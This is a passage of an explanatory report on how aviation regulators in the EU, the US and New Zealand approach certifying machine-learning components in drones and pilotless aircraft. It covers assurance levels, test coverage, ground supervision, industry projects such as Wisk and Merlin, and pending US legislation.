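For drones in the specific category, EU operators use the specific operations risk assessment (SORA). They first grade the risk to people on the ground, based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. They then grade the risk of meeting a crewed aircraft. Together, the grades place the operation at one of six levels, with stricter requirements for the drone, the crew and the procedures at higher levels.

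In the United States, operators must keep a small drone in sight unless the FAA permits otherwise. In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for flights beyond the operator's sight. Under the proposal, manufacturers would declare that a drone meets accepted industry standards instead of obtaining a type certificate. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the final version had been under White House review since July.

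The proposal would also require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically to give way to drones, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comments on this part in January.

The outcome could determine whether a drone needs a learned component. Ordinary code can process position broadcasts, but using a camera image to spot an aircraft that isn't broadcasting is a typical task for a neural network. If that aircraft has to give way, its pilot must spot the small drone instead.

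### Why a learned component cannot yet replace the pilot

The central difficulty for a pilotless passenger aircraft can be set out as an argument:

1. If a system replaces the pilot of a passenger aircraft, some of its failures can be catastrophic or hazardous.
2. A function needs level A if its failure can be catastrophic, and level B if its failure can be hazardous.
3. The guidance for learned components stops at level C.
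4. Therefore, a learned component cannot yet replace the pilot by itself.

Software errors can be catastrophic in some of a pilot's tasks but not in others. Choosing an inefficient cruising altitude makes the flight use more energy, whereas flying into a building may kill everyone on board. Mishearing a radio instruction is harmless if someone corrects it but could be deadly if nobody does. Designers therefore have to assess each task separately, including what would catch a mistake.

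ARP4754B, the industry standard for developing aircraft systems, allows an exception to the link between severity and assurance level. When two independent parts both protect against a catastrophe, one can meet level A while the other meets a level as low as C, provided that the second part cannot cause the catastrophe by itself. A learned component could be the level C part, but the level A part must then keep the aircraft safe when the learned component is wrong. EASA may be less willing to allow this reduction for learned components.

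The level C ceiling is the assumption most likely to change. EASA describes it as a starting point, and the joint standard is still a draft. The FAA has not published an equivalent ceiling, and an applicant can propose its own means of compliance in an issue paper. EASA has proposed extending the guidance to Level 3 systems, but that would not by itself raise the ceiling.

So the argument does not show that a learned pilot is illegal or impossible. It shows that an applicant would have to persuade an authority to accept evidence for which there is no agreed standard, and testing alone cannot supply that evidence at level A. Current projects mostly avoid the problem:

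| Company and aircraft | Human role | Learned components | Status or plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisk Generation 6, a four-passenger air taxi | Supervisor on the ground gives commands but cannot fly it | None, according to Wisk's FAQ | Flew in December 2025; passengers hoped for by 2030 |
| Merlin Pilot, fitted to a Cessna Caravan | System is meant to fly from take-off to touchdown | Understanding of radio speech | Third of four software reviews completed in August 2026 |
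| Reliable Robotics, also a Cessna Caravan | Operator on the ground handles the radio | Not specified in AIN's account | Approval planned for 2028 |
| Zipline delivery drones | Drones fly autonomously | Fixed software that draws on machine learning is the stated aim | Operating in several countries |

### Writing the pilot's job as ordinary code

The third premise does not apply to Wisk's plan. Wisk's *You Have Questions, We Have Answers*, an undated FAQ, states that the aircraft "does not use artificial intelligence or machine learning". If that remains true, DO-178C and its coverage criteria apply to all of the aircraft's software. The company may change its plans, however. Archer, an air taxi developer, completed its purchase of Wisk from Boeing on 1 December, according to AIN's *Archer Completes Acquisition of Boeing’s Wisk, Insitu, and SkyGrid* (2026).

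Wisk's *How Autonomous Flight Works* describes three "logic-driven" flight computers that vote on control decisions. It also describes several sensor systems that detect traffic and obstacles, but does not specify whether any of them uses a neural network. This matters because code can calculate a safe turn only after a sensor system has detected the other aircraft.

Voting protects against independent faults. If each computer fails with a probability of 10⁻⁴ in a given hour, the chance that at least two fail in that hour is about

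3 × (10⁻⁴)² = 3 × 10⁻⁸

But three computers with the same programming mistake will all make the same wrong decision. Wisk plans to use different hardware and software to reduce this risk. Copies of one neural network would have the same problem, and even different networks might fail together if their training data lacked the same conditions.

Conventional code is easier to use when the surroundings are predictable. Daleo reports in *Breaking New Ground* that Wisk's Generation 6 will fly predefined routes. At its test site in Hollister, California, Wisk has mounted its own transceivers on the landing pad to guide aircraft in poor visibility. The company plans to test landings there without GPS until early 2028, first with a piloted helicopter and later with Generation 6. With such equipment, the aircraft does not have to recognise an unfamiliar landing site in a camera image. But it can land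 only at prepared sites, which would not suit a drone that delivers to gardens.

### Giving the learned component a smaller job

Merlin's system uses a learned component for some tasks but not all. On a converted Caravan, a single-engine aeroplane, the system automates the controls, throttle, navigation and radio communication (Trank, 2024). New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority is leading the certification, and the FAA is taking part so that it can validate the result.

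In August 2026, the authority completed its third review of the system's flight control computer, which directs the aircraft's path, and its communication system, which interprets air traffic control instructions and generates replies (Ryan, *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification*, 2026). This review covered the software's testing against requirements, after the first review covered the software plans in 2023. The authority has accepted the test evidence for both parts, and one stage remains before final compliance (AIN, *Merlin Clears a Certification Hurdle for AI in the Cockpit*, 2026).

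Merlin also closed an issue paper on the machine learning that interprets speech. The company says it has agreed with the authority on the evidence regulators will require to evaluate that function. The agreement is a useful precedent, but it is a smaller step than finding the component safe. Accounts of the agreement do not give the function's assurance level, its error rate or the amount of test data required.

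An engineer whose company works on certifying Merlin's system had earlier recommended starting cautiously, with simple models trained offline, at levels C and D, and using DO-178C for the rest of the software (Pages, 2024, *Certification of Disruptive Tech in NZ*). He also pointed out that DO-178C does not provide for data-driven tests or for independence between training and test data.

Keeping the learned component small helps only if other parts of the system can catch its mistakes. Merlin's communication system can turn spoken instructions about heading, altitude and speed into commands for the flight control computer. If a controller clears the aircraft to 5,000 feet and the system interprets the altitude as 9,000, ordinary code may not catch the error. It could reject an altitude that is below the terrain or beyond the aircraft's capability, but 9,000 feet may pass both checks.

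The controller has another chance to correct the error when the system repeats "nine thousand" over the radio. That safeguard fails if the controller does not notice, or if the system repeats the right number but sends the wrong one to the flight controls. Counting correctly recognised words would therefore not be enough, and engineers would need to test the whole exchange with combinations of accent, radio noise, type of instruction and similar-sounding call signs.

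Reliable Robotics' system instead keeps the autopilot engaged throughout the flight and leaves radio calls to a person on the ground. An autopilot does not need machine learning, and having a person handle the radio could avoid the need for a learned speech component.

### Supervising from the ground

A person on the ground can help with unusual situations, but this does not necessarily lower the assurance level required for the onboard software. Wisk's supervisor will be able to send the aircraft to another landing site or order an immediate landing, but not fly it. The company also plans a ground interface that is not safety-critical, so the aircraft must handle an imminent collision or a failed sensor without help.

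If the radio link can fail, the aircraft needs to be able to land safely without it, and any function required for that landing can still cause a catastrophe. Even with a working link, a supervisor may have several minutes to choose a different landing site but only seconds to notice and correct a wrong turn.

Companies also want each supervisor to oversee several aircraft. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) describes a simulation in which Wisk's supervisors each handled three aircraft on routes in the San Francisco Bay Area and spoke to air traffic controllers during routine flights and emergencies. The researchers measured response times, delays, workload and situational awareness, and plan to use the results in further work on procedures.

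Suppose each aircraft needs the supervisor's full attention 5% of the time. If these periods are independent, then whenever one aircraft needs help, the chance that at least one of the other two also does is

1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%

Problems on the three supervised aircraft will often not be independent, because a thunderstorm or a closed landing site could affect all of them at once. Tests of supervision therefore need to cover simultaneous problems on different aircraft, including losing the radio link to one aircraft while the supervisor is busy with another.

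### Starting with cargo and empty land

Removing the passengers can make a failure less severe, particularly if the aircraft flies where few people live. A simple estimate of the risk on the ground is

expected deaths per flight hour = crash rate × people per square kilometre × area hit

Suppose a drone crashes once in 10,000 hours and kills everyone within an area of 100 square metres. Over farmland with five people per square kilometre, the expected number of deaths is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Over a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, it is 1,000 times higher. To match the farmland figure over the city, the drone could crash at most once in 10 million hours. Showing this would take about 30 million failure-free hours by the rule of thumb used earlier, compared with 30,000 for the original crash rate.

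Flying over farmland makes early cargo flights much easier to justify, but it does not remove every severe risk. A drone can collide with a passenger aircraft over an empty field, and a converted Caravan is heavy enough to destroy a house. These projects still need strong evidence that the aircraft can avoid traffic and stay on its approved route.

The FAA's eVTOL Integration Pilot Program lets companies fly missions before their aircraft have type certificates. Its eight projects span 28 states, and the FAA intends to use what it learns from them when it writes rules. In August 2026, the helicopter operator Bristow flew Elroy Air's Chaparral, an autonomous cargo aircraft, in the program's first uncrewed flights. Reliable Robotics flew its automated Caravan with a safety pilot on board and a remote pilot.

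Zipline, which already makes deliveries by drone, may be a closer guide to how learned components enter service. NBAA, a business aviation association, quotes the company's director of maintenance and airworthiness, who expects a "static set of code, leveraging machine learning" to operate aircraft. Such a system would be trained beforehand and would not keep learning in service. It is unclear from the quote which tasks the learned parts would perform.

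Flight experience over farmland is also incomplete evidence for flying over a city later. Engineers could use the set-difference measure described earlier to list the combinations of conditions that the city adds, such as glass buildings at dusk or cranes in strong wind. More hours over the same farms would add flight time without covering any of those combinations.

### Why coverage is harder close to the ground

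Air taxis and delivery drones spend much of their time near buildings, where conditions change over short distances. A weather station might record a steady westerly wind while the air behind a tower swirls in the opposite direction. Based on that reading, two landings would count as the same "strong westerly" test even if only one passed through the swirling air. Engineers would need to record local gusts and the position of nearby buildings, and show that the simulator reproduces their effects.

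Tests for detecting small obstacles such as wires need to vary the obstacle's distance and thickness as well as the light. If a camera has 4,000 pixels across a 90-degree view, a wire one centimetre thick fills only about half a pixel at 50 metres and about two and a half pixels at 10 metres. At 10 metres, a drone flying towards the wire at 10 metres per second would be one second away.

Landing sites vary in ways that are hard to list. An air taxi that uses ten prepared sites can be tested at all ten, but a drone that delivers to gardens will keep encountering new ones, so its developers have to rely on a sample. The 59 independent tests calculated earlier for a 5% failure rate would each need a different garden.

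Dense traffic multiplies the number of possible encounters. The simplified VerticalCAS domain had 192,000 combinations for one intruder in level flight. A second intruder adds its own relative altitude and time to closest approach, which, with the same bins, multiplies the total by 6,000, to about 1.15 billion, or roughly half as many if it does not matter which intruder is which. Pairwise coverage would need far fewer tests, but could miss a manoeuvre that avoids the first aircraft and hits the second.

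There are also few recorded flights for estimating how often each condition occurs. Merlin (2023) describes a trial in Alaska with 18 flights to six airports and just over 66 flight hours. Even 66 representative hours without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that a system fails less than about once every 22 hours.

Archer puts the combined experience of Wisk and the two other businesses it bought at nearly 2 million autonomous flight hours. If every hour had been representative of air taxi flights and free of dangerous failures, the total would support a dangerous failure rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is still 15 times the target for a hazardous failure condition. But the businesses include a maker of military drones, whose aircraft, software and missions differ from those of an air taxi.

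### Speed, caution and the bills before Congress

Besides acceptable rules, developers want faster answers from the FAA. The Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act, the certification bill mentioned earlier, would give the agency 180 days to publish its plan for issue papers and industry standards, and 270 days to publish expected time ranges for steps such as special conditions and proposed means of compliance.

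A Senate committee approved its version in July 2026, and a House committee approved an amended version in September. Ryan (2026), in *Congress Targets AAM Certification Timelines*, explains that the time ranges would not be binding. The FAA could exclude complex matters, and applicants could not sue over a missed date. The Senate version would also require the FAA to consult its own inspectors and engineers, as well as the main airline pilots' organisation.

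The case for speed is partly about predictability, since a company that waits two years to learn which tests an authority will accept may have to repeat its data collection. Senator Ted Budd, who supports the bill, argues that prioritizing new aircraft would bring innovative technology into service quickly. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) sees similar benefits in the drone rule for emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics. Delay can also make people less safe if it keeps a useful emergency service from operating.

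The case for caution is that deciding faster does not supply missing evidence. According to Ryan's report on the drone rule, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Even a nonbinding schedule could pressure officials to accept a weak argument. The exemption for complex matters reduces that risk but may also exclude the learned components for which applicants most need clear answers.

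The House bill would require uncrewed aircraft to have safety, performance and redundancy comparable to those of crewed aircraft on similar missions. Ryan (2026), in *House Panel Advances AAM Certification Bill*, points out that the bill neither defines "comparable" nor mentions AI certification. The definition could greatly affect how much evidence is needed. Testing alone would take 100 times as many hours to support a benchmark of one fatal accident in 10 million hours as to support one in 100,000 hours.

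The bill's procedural features are therefore its better ones for learned components. With published criteria for issue papers, applicants could learn earlier when they need to negotiate. Publishing the criteria would not settle how much coverage a network needs or raise the level C ceiling.

International differences could also slow projects. In June 2026, the FAA and EASA agreed to expand their cooperation after a joint safety conference in Virginia. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that they plan to align approval routes for advanced technologies, use more operational data in rulemaking and speed up the introduction of automated flight deck systems. Leaders of both agencies said cooperation could support innovation while maintaining safety.

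The announced commitments do not cover specific evidence requirements, such as which landing conditions an applicant must test. Senior officials from both agencies will review progress regularly, and the next conference is due in Cologne in June 2027.
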